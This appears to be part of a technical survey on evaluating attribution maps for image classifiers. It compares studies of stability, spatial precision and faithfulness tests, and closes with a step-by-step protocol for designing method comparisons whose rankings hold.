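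The certified radius of 0.10 is very small. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, a change of that size moves each value by 0.00026. That is less than a tenth of one grey level out of 255, too little for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. If the whole change fell on a single value, it would move that value by about 26 grey levels. Ghorbani and colleagues used attacks that could move every value by 8 levels, which is a total change of size 12 or so. That is about 120 times the certified radius, so the certificate does not rule out those attacks.

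The procedure estimates the probabilities from only 100 noisy copies, so it needs a margin for sampling error. At τ = 0.75 and 99.9% confidence, nearly 90 of the 100 copies have to give a pixel the same label. At τ = 0.95, Anani and colleagues found that the share of certified pixels fell to zero for all methods. This is because a pixel whose true probability is exactly 0.95 has a 0.6% chance of getting the same label in all 100 copies, so even a unanimous result does not give 99.9% confidence, which would require at least 135 copies.

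### What the certified scores reward

The main stability score is the share of pixels certified as either important or unimportant. When K is small, even a meaningless map scores well. If a method returned new random scores every time, then at K = 10% each pixel would fall outside the top 10% in 90% of copies. This is above the 75% threshold, so about 70% of the pixels would be certified as unimportant before correcting for the number of pixels tested. At K = 50%, the same map would get almost no certificates. The score is therefore informative only when K is above 25%, or when the evaluator counts important pixels separately.

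To measure spatial precision, Anani and colleagues used the grid test on 2 × 2 mosaics, but calculated the fraction of pixels certified as important that lay in the correct tile. Uncertified pixels do not count, so a method can get a perfect score from one certified pixel in that tile.

Stable methods are also at a disadvantage for large K. The correct tile covers 25% of the mosaic, so a method that certifies its entire top 50% can put at most half of those pixels in the tile and cannot score above 0.5. The limit is 0.83 at K = 30% and disappears at K = 25%. A method that abstains almost everywhere avoids this limit because the few pixels it certifies can all fit in the tile.

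For maps computed at the input layer of ResNet-18 with the default K of 50%, the plain gradient had the highest certified grid score of the backpropagation methods, although hardly any of its pixels were certified. At K = 10%, LRP, RISE and occlusion had nearly perfect scores. On some deeper ResNets, the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients also had the highest certified grid scores, with almost no certified pixels.

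### Why RISE and LRP did well

Anani and colleagues tested twelve methods on 100 ImageNet photographs and 100 mosaics. They used ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and ViT-B/16, but did not apply LRP or CAM to the transformer. RISE had the largest share of certified pixels at the input layer, followed by LRP. The other backpropagation methods had shares close to zero. RISE and LRP also localised well, and deleting the pixels certified as important in their maps produced the steepest fall in ResNet-18's confidence. Anani and colleagues recommend these two methods because they did well on all three measures.

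RISE's result is expected, given its spatial averaging. Its masks started as 6 × 6 grids, so each cell was about 37 pixels across in a photograph, even though the comparison treats RISE as an input-layer method. The study used 6,000 masks per layer. If the software reused the same masks for every noisy copy, their sampling error would also repeat and look like stability.

LRP's maps have much finer detail. The version here uses the z⁺ rule in most convolutional layers, so this detail probably depends very little on the class, as Sixt and colleagues found. It should also be stable. LRP's good grid score does not rule out such weak dependence on the class, because the score reflects only which tile the map highlights.

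### All methods on one grid

Anani and colleagues also computed every method at the last spatial layer, which on ResNet-18 gives all of them the same 7 × 7 grid for an ordinary photograph. This removes the difference in native resolution. The resulting maps differ from shrunken pixel-level maps, because a gradient that stops at the last layer never passes through the earlier ones.

All the methods became more stable at this layer, so Grad-CAM's stability is not due to its formula alone. But the class-activation methods still had more certified pixels than Integrated Gradients and gradient times input as the radius grew.

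That remaining lead may be an artifact on ResNet-18, where gradient times input at this layer is the same as Grad-CAM before its final ReLU. The ReLU sets negative scores to zero, which creates ties. If fewer than half the pixels are positive, the top 50% must include some of these tied pixels, and the software may pick the same ones every time. Those pixels would then be certified as important despite scoring zero. Breaking ties at random would show whether this explains the lead.

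At the last layer, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation had more certified pixels than the other methods, but their localisation was no better than chance. Anani and colleagues attribute the two methods' nearly constant maps to max-pooling. On the ResNets, global average pooling is enough to explain them, because it makes the gradient at this layer the same in every cell.

The results change on ViT-B/16, where class-activation methods did poorly at the last layer and RISE kept the best balance.

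### The most stable method is often not the most precise

Raatikainen and Rahtu measured mass share and stability on four networks, using photographs from COCO. For stability, they cropped each photograph to between 75% and 90% of its area and enlarged the crop. They applied the same crop to the original photograph's map to align it with the map of the enlarged crop, then calculated the rank correlation between the two. Each cell of the table gives the correlation first, then the mass share.

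| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16-BN | ViT-B/32 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.88, 30.5% | 0.78, 29.2% | 0.67, 26.7% | 0.59, 14.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.91, 20.4% | 0.89, 22.0% | 0.63, 27.7% | 0.46, 13.2% |
| LayerCAM | 0.91, 20.3% | 0.88, 22.3% | 0.51, 30.6% | 0.48, 22.5% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.47, 24.5% | 0.57, 21.7% | 0.13, 16.5% | 0.11, 16.7% |

The most stable method was not the most precise on any of the four networks. Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM were the most stable on the two convolutional networks, but Grad-CAM put far more of its score on the object. On the transformers, Grad-CAM was the most stable and LayerCAM was the most precise. Raatikainen and Rahtu report that Grad-CAM was worse than a random map at locating the object on Swin-T.

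Map size probably explains the results for convolutional networks. Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM produce broader maps, which lowers their mass share and may also make the ranking of the scores more stable.

Raatikainen and Rahtu conclude that a map must be reasonably stable to be accurate. Guided Backpropagation is an exception in their ResNet-50 results. Its correlation was only 0.47, but it had a higher mass share than Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM. Its mass share may depend more on object edges than on the class. That is a reason to doubt mass share as a measure of accuracy, but it doesn't show that a high mass share requires stability.

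They also made short videos that zoom slowly into a photograph and compared the maps of consecutive frames. On ViT-B/32, LayerCAM's correlation was 0.93 between frames but 0.51 after the crop. Grad-CAM++'s correlation on ResNet-50 fell only from 0.99 to 0.91. A method that looks stable under tiny movements can therefore be much less stable under a moderate one, especially on a transformer.

### How one background can affect both scores

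*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) compares seven methods on five criteria. The table shows averages over two datasets, PASCAL VOC and COCO, and two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16. Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation subtracts a map for the opposite of the class from a map made with the z⁺ rule. The last column shows what fraction of the pixels above half the map's maximum lie on the object.

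| Method | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | Pointing game | Marked area on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.002 | 0.750 | 0.217 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.013 | 0.754 | 0.577 |
| Occlusion | 0.014 | 0.512 | 0.389 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation | 0.021 | 0.709 | 0.582 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.041 | 0.551 | 0.470 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.116 | 0.557 | 0.458 |
| Input gradient | 0.168 | 0.536 | 0.435 |

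Whether stable methods look more precise here depends on how precision is measured. Across the seven methods, the rank correlation between stability and precision is 0.57 for the pointing game and −0.18 for the marked area. Seven methods are too few for either correlation to be strong evidence on its own. The change of sign comes mostly from RISE, which ranks second on one measure and last on the other.

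Li and colleagues blame RISE's low score on masked images that look unlike the training data. RISE's constant background could also produce a low score. In the muzzle-or-tail example, where the lawn has a value of 0.75 and the muzzle 1, a cutoff at half the maximum selects the whole image, so the map scores the same as a uniform one. The background could also make RISE look more stable. If the software divides the map by its maximum, all the values lie between 0.75 and 1, a quarter of the range they could otherwise span. Subtracting the minimum before scoring would remove both effects.

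The stability ranking also depends on how much the image changes. In a trial on five photographs, RISE and occlusion were the most stable under small changes, while RISE and Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation were the most stable under larger ones. The results in the table are for a small change and only 50 photographs from each dataset.

Li and colleagues found clearer evidence about coarse grids when they extended BAM, the benchmark that pastes objects into scenes, to 53 kinds of object and 100 kinds of scene. Grad-CAM had the highest model contrast score on both ResNet-50 and VGG16, having also ranked first in Yang and Kim's original test. That score favours dense maps, so Li and colleagues also compared the share of each map that falls on the object. By this measure, Grad-CAM came last of five methods on ResNet-50, which has a 7 × 7 grid, with a score of 0.205, and second on VGG16,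 which has a 14 × 14 grid, with 0.693. The result fits the idea that a finer grid lets Grad-CAM keep its attribution on the object, though the networks differ in other ways too.

### Changing the network instead of the map

Averaging works on the map after the network has produced a noisy gradient. Another approach is to train the network to produce less noisy gradients.

*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary networks with robust ones, which are trained to withstand deliberate attacks. The study used five network designs, nine attribution methods and 2,000 photographs per pair of networks. It left out photographs in which the object's box covers more than half the image, because a map with a blob in the centre scores well on those. Robust training significantly improved localisation for the gradient-based methods but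 made no significant difference for class-activation and masking methods.

Their study does not measure stability. Bansal and colleagues found that robust training made gradient maps far more stable under noise. Together, the two studies suggest that robust training can improve both the stability and the precision of gradient maps, but neither shows both improvements on the same maps. Robust training also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about the same amount in both studies.

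Training on a mixture of ordinary images and images altered to fool the network may be a better compromise. Two ResNet-50 networks trained this way had accuracies of 77.0% and 77.3%, slightly above the ordinary network's 76.2%. Their maps localised objects better than the ordinary network's but worse than the robust network's. It is not yet known whether their maps are also more stable.

The deletion and insertion tests cannot show whether the robust networks' maps are more faithful. For all three families of methods, robust networks did better on deletion and ordinary ones did better on insertion. Nourelahi and colleagues attribute this to the networks' confidence, which averaged 0.89 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.56 for the robust one. A network that starts with a lower probability has a lower curve in both tests, regardless of the map.

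*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (July 2026) trains a network directly for consistent attributions. It uses a search method called LIMA, which adds image regions one at a time until the predicted class's probability reaches 0.7. The software then flips the photograph and trains the network so that LIMA would pick the mirrored regions in the same order. It skips photographs that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, and those where LIMA marks too large an area.

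| ViT-B/16 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stability under flipping | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Marked area, LIMA | 55.0% | 31.0% |
| Pointing game, LIMA | 0.824 | 0.891 |
| Mass share, LIMA | 0.551 | 0.683 |
| Pointing game, Grad-ECLIP | 0.866 | 0.864 |
| Mass share, Grad-ECLIP | 0.740 | 0.750 |

Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes fell by only 0.28 percentage points, so this training reduces accuracy far less than robust training. But the localisation gains in the table are mostly for LIMA, which the training optimised, and not for Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method not used in the training. On the larger ViT-L/16, Grad-ECLIP's hit rate did rise from 0.491 to 0.559, though an earlier training method reached 0.563.

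The gain in stability is also hard to interpret because the score combines the overlap between the regions marked before and after the flip with a penalty for marking too much of the image. Two unrelated regions that each cover 55% of an image would have an expected overlap of 0.38, well above the reported 0.14. The penalty must lower the starting score substantially, unless the regions overlap less than expected by chance or were much smaller on the photographs used for this test. Since the marked area shrank by almost half, some of the rise to 0.27 probably reflects a smaller penalty. Reporting the plain overlap next to the overlap expected by chance would separate the change in overlap from the change in penalty.

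### The studies side by side

The table lists the best performers on each study's own measures.

| Study | Methods and networks | Stability measure | Most stable | Precision measure | Most precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 7 methods; ResNet-50, VGG16 | Max-sensitivity | RISE | Pointing game; marked area on the object | Grad-CAM; Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation |
| Raatikainen and Rahtu | 6 methods, 5 of them for stability; 2 convolutional networks, 2 transformers | Rank correlation after a crop, with realignment | Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM on convolutional networks; Grad-CAM on transformers | Mass share | Grad-CAM on convolutional networks; LayerCAM on transformers |
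| Nourelahi and colleagues | 9 methods; 12 convolutional networks | None | Not tested | Overlap with boxes | CAM where it applies, then Grad-CAM |
| Anani and colleagues | 12 methods; 4 convolutional networks, 1 transformer | Share of certified pixels, input layer | RISE, then LRP | Certified grid score, ResNet-18 input layer, K = 10% | LRP, RISE and occlusion |
| Kim and colleagues | 14 methods; ResNet-50, VGG16 | Stability score under random noise | Sharing Ratio Decomposition, pixel scale | Pointing game | Sharing Ratio Decomposition, at 28 × 28 on VGG16 and pixel scale on ResNet-50 |
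| *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* | 4 training regimes; ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 | Overlap after a flip, with an area penalty | Its own training | Pointing game and mass share | Its own training with LIMA; mixed with Grad-ECLIP |

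## Designing a comparison whose ranking holds

An attribution map can be stable and mark a dog precisely even if the network relied on the lawn around it. A comparison of attribution methods therefore also needs a score for faithfulness. Most faithfulness scores come from removing parts of the image and recording how the network's output changes, but the ranking of methods often depends on how the evaluator removes those parts.

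### Deletion, insertion and correlation

The deletion test removes pixels in order, starting with the highest-scored, and records the class probability after each step. A good map makes the probability fall quickly. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, summarise the curve by the area over it:

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σₖ (f(x) − f(xₖ)), averaged over all images

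Here xₖ is the image after k removals and L is the number of removals. Evaluators also run the test backwards, removing the lowest-scored pixels first. The drop should then be small if the map is good. The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the highest-scored pixels first. If it uses the same fill colour, it produces the same images as the backwards deletion test, in reverse order.

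The two orders of deletion can lead to different conclusions about a map even when nothing goes wrong. An example is the classifier that outputs 1 if a muzzle or a tail is visible, applied to an image divided into a muzzle, a tail, a patch of lawn and a patch of sky.

| Order of scores in the map | Highest first (higher is better) | Lowest first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Muzzle, tail, lawn, sky | 0.60 | 0.20 |
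| Muzzle, lawn, sky, tail | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Random order (average) | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The map that ranks the tail last gets the worst possible score in one column and the best possible score in the other, because removing the muzzle changes nothing while the tail is visible, but the muzzle alone is enough for the classifier. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats these as separate criteria. Comprehensiveness is how far the output falls when the marked features are removed, and sufficiency is how well those features alone preserve the output.

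A third kind of test, faithfulness correlation, hides random sets of pixels and correlates the total attribution in each set with the drop in the output. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, the average correlations ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085, with no statistically significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57).

The design of the test probably explains much of this. Each image's score came from 20 random sets of 224 pixels, each covering less than half a percent of a 224 × 224 image. Even if attribution and output were unrelated, a correlation computed from 20 pairs would have a standard deviation of about 0.23. Nishankar and colleagues observed a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25 between images, so the score for a single image was almost entirely noise.

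### Images the network has never seen

Like masking methods, all these tests leave it unclear whether the output fell because the network lost evidence or because the altered image differed from its training images. Hooker and colleagues tried to remove this ambiguity in 2019 with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It deletes each method's top-scored pixels from the training and test images, then trains a new network on what is left. The more accuracy the new network loses, the better the method. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, notes that several attribution methods did little better than random rankings on this test.

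Comparing eight methods at five levels of deletion with ROAR requires training 40 new networks, and more if any are repeated with another seed. ROAR also scores only whole methods, not individual maps. More importantly, it tests whether the deleted pixels were necessary for learning the task, not whether the original network used them. If the original network relies only on muzzles and a method's maps mark them correctly, the new network can learn to recognise tails instead. Its accuracy then stays high, so the method gets a bad score even though its maps were correct.

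The shape of the deleted region can also reveal the image's class. If a map marks the exact outline of a dog, deleting those pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole, and the new network can learn to recognise the hole. According to *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Rong and colleagues found that the two orders of deletion gave inconsistent rankings under ROAR and attributed this to the information in the hole's shape. Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. This hides the shape of the hole and makes retraining unnecessary, but the network may still respond to the filled-in values.

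In their 2024 benchmark, Hesse and colleagues instead train the network on images with missing patches, so that the test images fall within its training distribution. They then remove one patch at a time and compute the rank correlation, across patches, between the drop in the output and the patch's total attribution. The training does not depend on any attribution method, so the same network can be used to test all of them. Unlike deletion curves, the score can also be compared between networks.

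This handles the problem of unfamiliar images well, but it has drawbacks. The maps explain a specially trained network, which may use different evidence than the network a developer wants to check. Like occlusion, the test misses evidence that has a substitute. In the muzzle-or-tail example, every drop is zero, so the correlation is undefined for every map. Occlusion with the same patches and fill would also get a perfect score, because its attributions are those drops.

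### Treating images as raters

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed a check from psychology, where researchers ask whether different raters agree. They treated each image as a rater that ranks the attribution methods, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An α of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are random. The study used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, one small convolutional network, four attribution methods and an edge drawing. It filled removed pixels with either the average colour or random colours.

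Deletion with the average colour had the highest α, 0.48, well below the 0.65 that researchers often treat as a minimum. The same test with random colours reached only 0.22. A test that correlates each pixel's attribution with the effect of removing that pixel never exceeded 0.18.

These low values of α are compatible with a reliable average ranking. With only two methods and many images, α = (2p − 1)², where p is the share of images on which the better method wins. An α of 0.48 then means that it wins on 85% of images, and an α of 0.04 means that it wins on 60%. Over 10,000 images, a 60% win rate leaves no real doubt about which method wins more often. But for a single X-ray, the method with the best average may not produce the best map.

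The average rankings also depended on how pixels were replaced and in what order, which more images would not fix. Gradient times input came first when the fill was the average colour, but DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, came first when the fill was random. Removing the lowest-scored pixels first roughly reversed the ranking: the edge drawing and deep Taylor decomposition, a relevance-propagation method, did best, and gradient times input came last.

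Tomsett and colleagues give two likely causes for the reversal. An edge map gives its lowest scores to large areas of flat colour, and repainting those in the average colour removes little that the network uses. Gradient times input and DeepSHAP also produce negative scores, so the test removes the evidence against the class first. Removing that evidence should raise the class probability, but for 59% of the images the probability was already above 0.99 and could barely rise. On the 1,600 images with a probability of 0.8 or less, both methods beat random removal. Using the raw class score instead of the probability might avoid this ceiling.

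Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied the same check to scores from mosaics. Each mosaic has two tiles of the class being explained and two of other classes. Precision is the share of positive attribution that falls in the explained class's tiles, as in the grid test. On ResNet-50, α for precision was 0.88 for mosaics of tabby cats and sports cars, and 0.71 for mosaics drawn from all of ImageNet. On VGG11, it stayed below 0.6.

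The higher agreement does not prove that mosaics are a better test, because agreement also depends on how different the compared methods are. In the study by Tomsett and colleagues, leaving out the edge drawing lowered the best α from 0.48 to 0.37, because the drawing's consistently poor rank had made the rankings appear more alike from image to image. Values of α from different sets of methods are therefore not comparable.

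Fresz and colleagues also score negative attribution. Specificity is the fraction of the total absolute attribution in the wrong tiles that is negative. Suppose a map puts +9 in the correct tiles and +1 and −0.1 in the wrong ones. Its precision is 0.90 but its specificity is 0.09, because the method rarely assigns negative attribution anywhere. No method in their study did well on every metric.

### Testing the scores with maps that know nothing

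In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared nine attribution methods with three control maps: random numbers, an edge drawing and a central blob. They scored all twelve with 14 measures, using 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. A good faithfulness measure should rank all three controls near the bottom, but no faithfulness measure did so consistently across the networks and datasets.

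On ResNet-50, deletion ranked the random map well, whether it removed single pixels or whole patches. *AgroVisNet* reports a similar result on diseased leaves. Random removal scatters holes over the whole image, which may disrupt a network's prediction more than one compact hole over the object. Another measure, which tracks how steadily the prediction rises as pixels are restored, ranked the central blob best on one dataset and worst on another.

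The fill colour mattered as well. Stassin and colleagues compared black, white and two kinds of random fill using Kendall's τ, which rises with the share of method pairs that two rankings put in the same order. For pixel deletion, the rankings from some pairs of fills had a τ below 0.2, so they agreed on fewer than 60% of method pairs, where chance would give 50%. Patch deletion was much steadier, with τ always above 0.85. Patches are therefore the safer choice if an evaluator can use only one fill, but they do not stop the random map from ranking well.

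Controls also exposed faults in other kinds of measure. A control that produced a new random map each time scored well on randomisation tests, as noisy maps tend to. The edge drawing scored among the best methods on the local Lipschitz estimate.

### What the large benchmarks found

If single measures are unreliable, one option is to use many, as Klein and colleagues did with the 20 measures in their benchmark, LATEC, which includes 3D scans and point clouds as well as photographs. For each measure, they take each method's median score on every combination of network and dataset, average these medians, and rank the methods by the result. They report each method's mean rank over the measures, along with the standard deviation.

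The standard deviation is the most useful part of this remedy because the mean can hide disagreement between measures. LRP Attention, which combines attention weights with relevance propagation, has a mean faithfulness rank of 7.5 on images, slightly better than average. But its ranks on the eleven faithfulness measures run from first, on three of them, to last. Their standard deviation is 6.0, whereas ranks drawn at random from 1 to 17 would have one of about 4.9.

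Mean ranks also depend on how many similar measures the evaluator includes. Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many reference inputs, partly because it had the best mean stability rank on images (4.2). It ranked first on three of the six stability measures, but all three are versions of relative stability and produce almost the same ranking of the 17 methods. On the other three, it ranked sixth, seventh and ninth.

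Counting the three versions as one measure changes its mean rank to 5.8 and Guided Backpropagation's from 8.0 to 6.3, so a lead of nearly four places shrinks to half a place. In FASS, Expected Gradients (under the name GradientSHAP) was much less stable than Grad-CAM. Evaluators should check for near-duplicate measures before averaging, or average within each family of measures first.

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* compares eight attribution methods using only deletion. Its benchmark, Meta-Rank, has 26 test cases, which cover six convolutional networks, four datasets and both orders of removal. The table shows how often two rankings had a Spearman correlation above 0.8 when one condition changed.

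| What changed | Pairs of rankings that agreed strongly |
|---|---|
| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Order of removal | 0 of 9 |

Filling in the removed pixels with ROAD did not help. Across four cases that differed in network, dataset or order of removal, no two rankings reached an agreement of 0.8.

Rankings did agree between checkpoints, copies of one network saved during training. For a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, the ranking after 200 passes through the data was nearly the same as after 100 or 150. The disagreements between networks are therefore unlikely to be random noise in the test. But checkpoints from one run share much of what they have learned, so their agreement does not show that retraining the network from scratch would produce the same ranking.

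Klein and colleagues concluded more optimistically that rankings mostly carry over between networks and datasets, with exceptions for class-activation methods and LRP. Part of the disagreement may come from the threshold. With eight methods, moving one method four places lowers the correlation to 0.76, which counts as a failure in the table. Several of the eight methods in Meta-Rank are also closely related. Small differences can make gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP swap places, while a set that ranges from LIME to attention maps has larger gaps between methods. Averaging over many images and settings also hides some of the changes in rank.

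Meta-Rank combines the cases into a single ranking. For each pair of methods, it counts the share P of cases in which one beats the other and converts it to log(P/(1 − P)). It then finds one score per method so that the differences between scores match these values. Winning 20 of 26 cases gives a difference of log(20/6) = 1.2. Gradient times input came first with a score of 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08.

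Those scores need error bars. The gap between the top two methods corresponds to winning about 15 of 26 cases, which could easily happen by chance. Gradient times input assigns zero attribution to black pixels and misses saturated evidence, so its first place is as much a reason to be careful with deletion tests as a reason to recommend the method.

### Do better scores help people?

A method that ranks first on a benchmark may still not help the people who read its maps. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* by having people classify images with a network's help. Automatic scores for the maps correlated poorly with how well the people and the network did together. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, showing people the maps led to worse results than letting the network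 decide alone. The results in *Sparks of Explainability* support the same conclusion.

Because a map's usefulness is separate from its faithfulness, a method meant for radiologists needs both a user study and a faithfulness test.

User studies also need controls. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) examined a popular design in which people look at images that strongly activate part of a network, then choose which of two new images would also activate it. When the researchers replaced the example images with nearly uninformative ones, accuracy should have dropped to 50%. It was still 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently because people could rule out wrong answers. An earlier study had scored ResNet-50 at 83% and ViT-B/32 at 80%. Subtracting the control results puts ViT-B/32 ahead, with a gain of about 26 percentage points compared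 with 23 for ResNet-50.

Colin and colleagues then compared six vision transformers, using responses from 377 participants. They tested how well people understand the patterns each network has learned, rather than how well attribution methods work. Participants saw examples of a pattern with heat maps from RISE, then clicked where they expected the pattern in a new image. On a scale where chance is 50, an ordinary supervised ViT-B scored 86 and DINOv2, a large general-purpose network trained without labels, scored 71. Yet participants who described the patterns in words were most confident about DINOv2's patterns. Asking people whether an explanation makes sense is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they can use it.

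The clicking task used a RISE map as its answer key, so an error by RISE could count as an error by the participant. Colin and colleagues rescored the clicks using a different attribution method and got broadly the same ranking. Any study that uses a heat map as its answer key should repeat the scoring with a second method.

### The comparison step by step

These results suggest a sequence of steps for comparing attribution methods. Each step guards against an error that has affected published rankings.

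1. *State the use.* Decide what the maps are for, and name the main score before computing any. A doctor who wants to find a small tumour needs spatial precision against expert outlines, while a developer looking for shortcuts needs to know whether a map would reveal a printed tag. Choosing afterwards makes it easy to pick whichever score favours a preferred method.

2. *Fix the class, the layer, the treatment of signs and the scaling.* State whether the maps explain the predicted class or the labelled one, and whether they use the raw score or the probability. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* lists the choice of class among the settings that affect deletion tests, along with the fill and the size of the removed regions. Discarding negative scores can double a mass share, and dividing maps by their maximum can make dense maps look unstable. Give every method the same amount of tuning,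 on images that are not part of the test.

3. *Match the resolution.* Average every map over the coarsest grid in the comparison, often 7 × 7, and score these versions alongside the originals. Otherwise a coarse method may get credit merely for averaging away speckle. If the lead disappears on the common grid, it came from the grid.

4. *Filter and realign.* For stability, keep only prediction-preserving changes and undo any shift or rotation before comparing maps. This avoids blaming the method for a changed prediction or a moved object. Report how many pairs remain, because an implausibly low number can reveal a software fault, as it probably does in FASS.

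5. *Include control maps.* Put a uniform map, a central blob, an edge drawing and a new random map through every test. They show how much of a score comes from large objects, central framing or scattered holes. If a control beats most real methods on a faithfulness test, change the fill or the size of the removed regions before ranking anything.

6. *Use planted evidence.* Train a network to rely on a mark of known position, and confirm by removing the mark that the network uses it. This separates a map that is wrong about the network from one that merely disagrees with a person's outline. The mark should be about as large as the evidence expected in practice, since Grad-CAM can locate a whole tile and still miss a wire.

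7. *Repeat over seeds and networks.* Run methods that use random draws several times, and train each network design from several starts. More images cannot replace this. Suppose one method leads another by 0.03 on 2,000 images, and the difference varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.25. The error from sampling images is only 0.006. But if the lead also varies between trained networks with a standard deviation of 0.04, the uncertainty is about 0.04 with one network and 0.02 with five. A lead that looked certain with one network is then still in doubt with five.

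8. *Report each score separately, with its uncertainty.* Resample both images and networks, and report how often each method comes first. Show deletion and insertion results for each fill too. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-colour and blurred fills, which reduces dependence on any one of them but hides whether the ranking changed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise recommends reporting disagreements between measures. A single combined score would have hidden the reversal that Elangovan and Ting found between two attribution methods, and the larger one between overlap and correlation in the same data.
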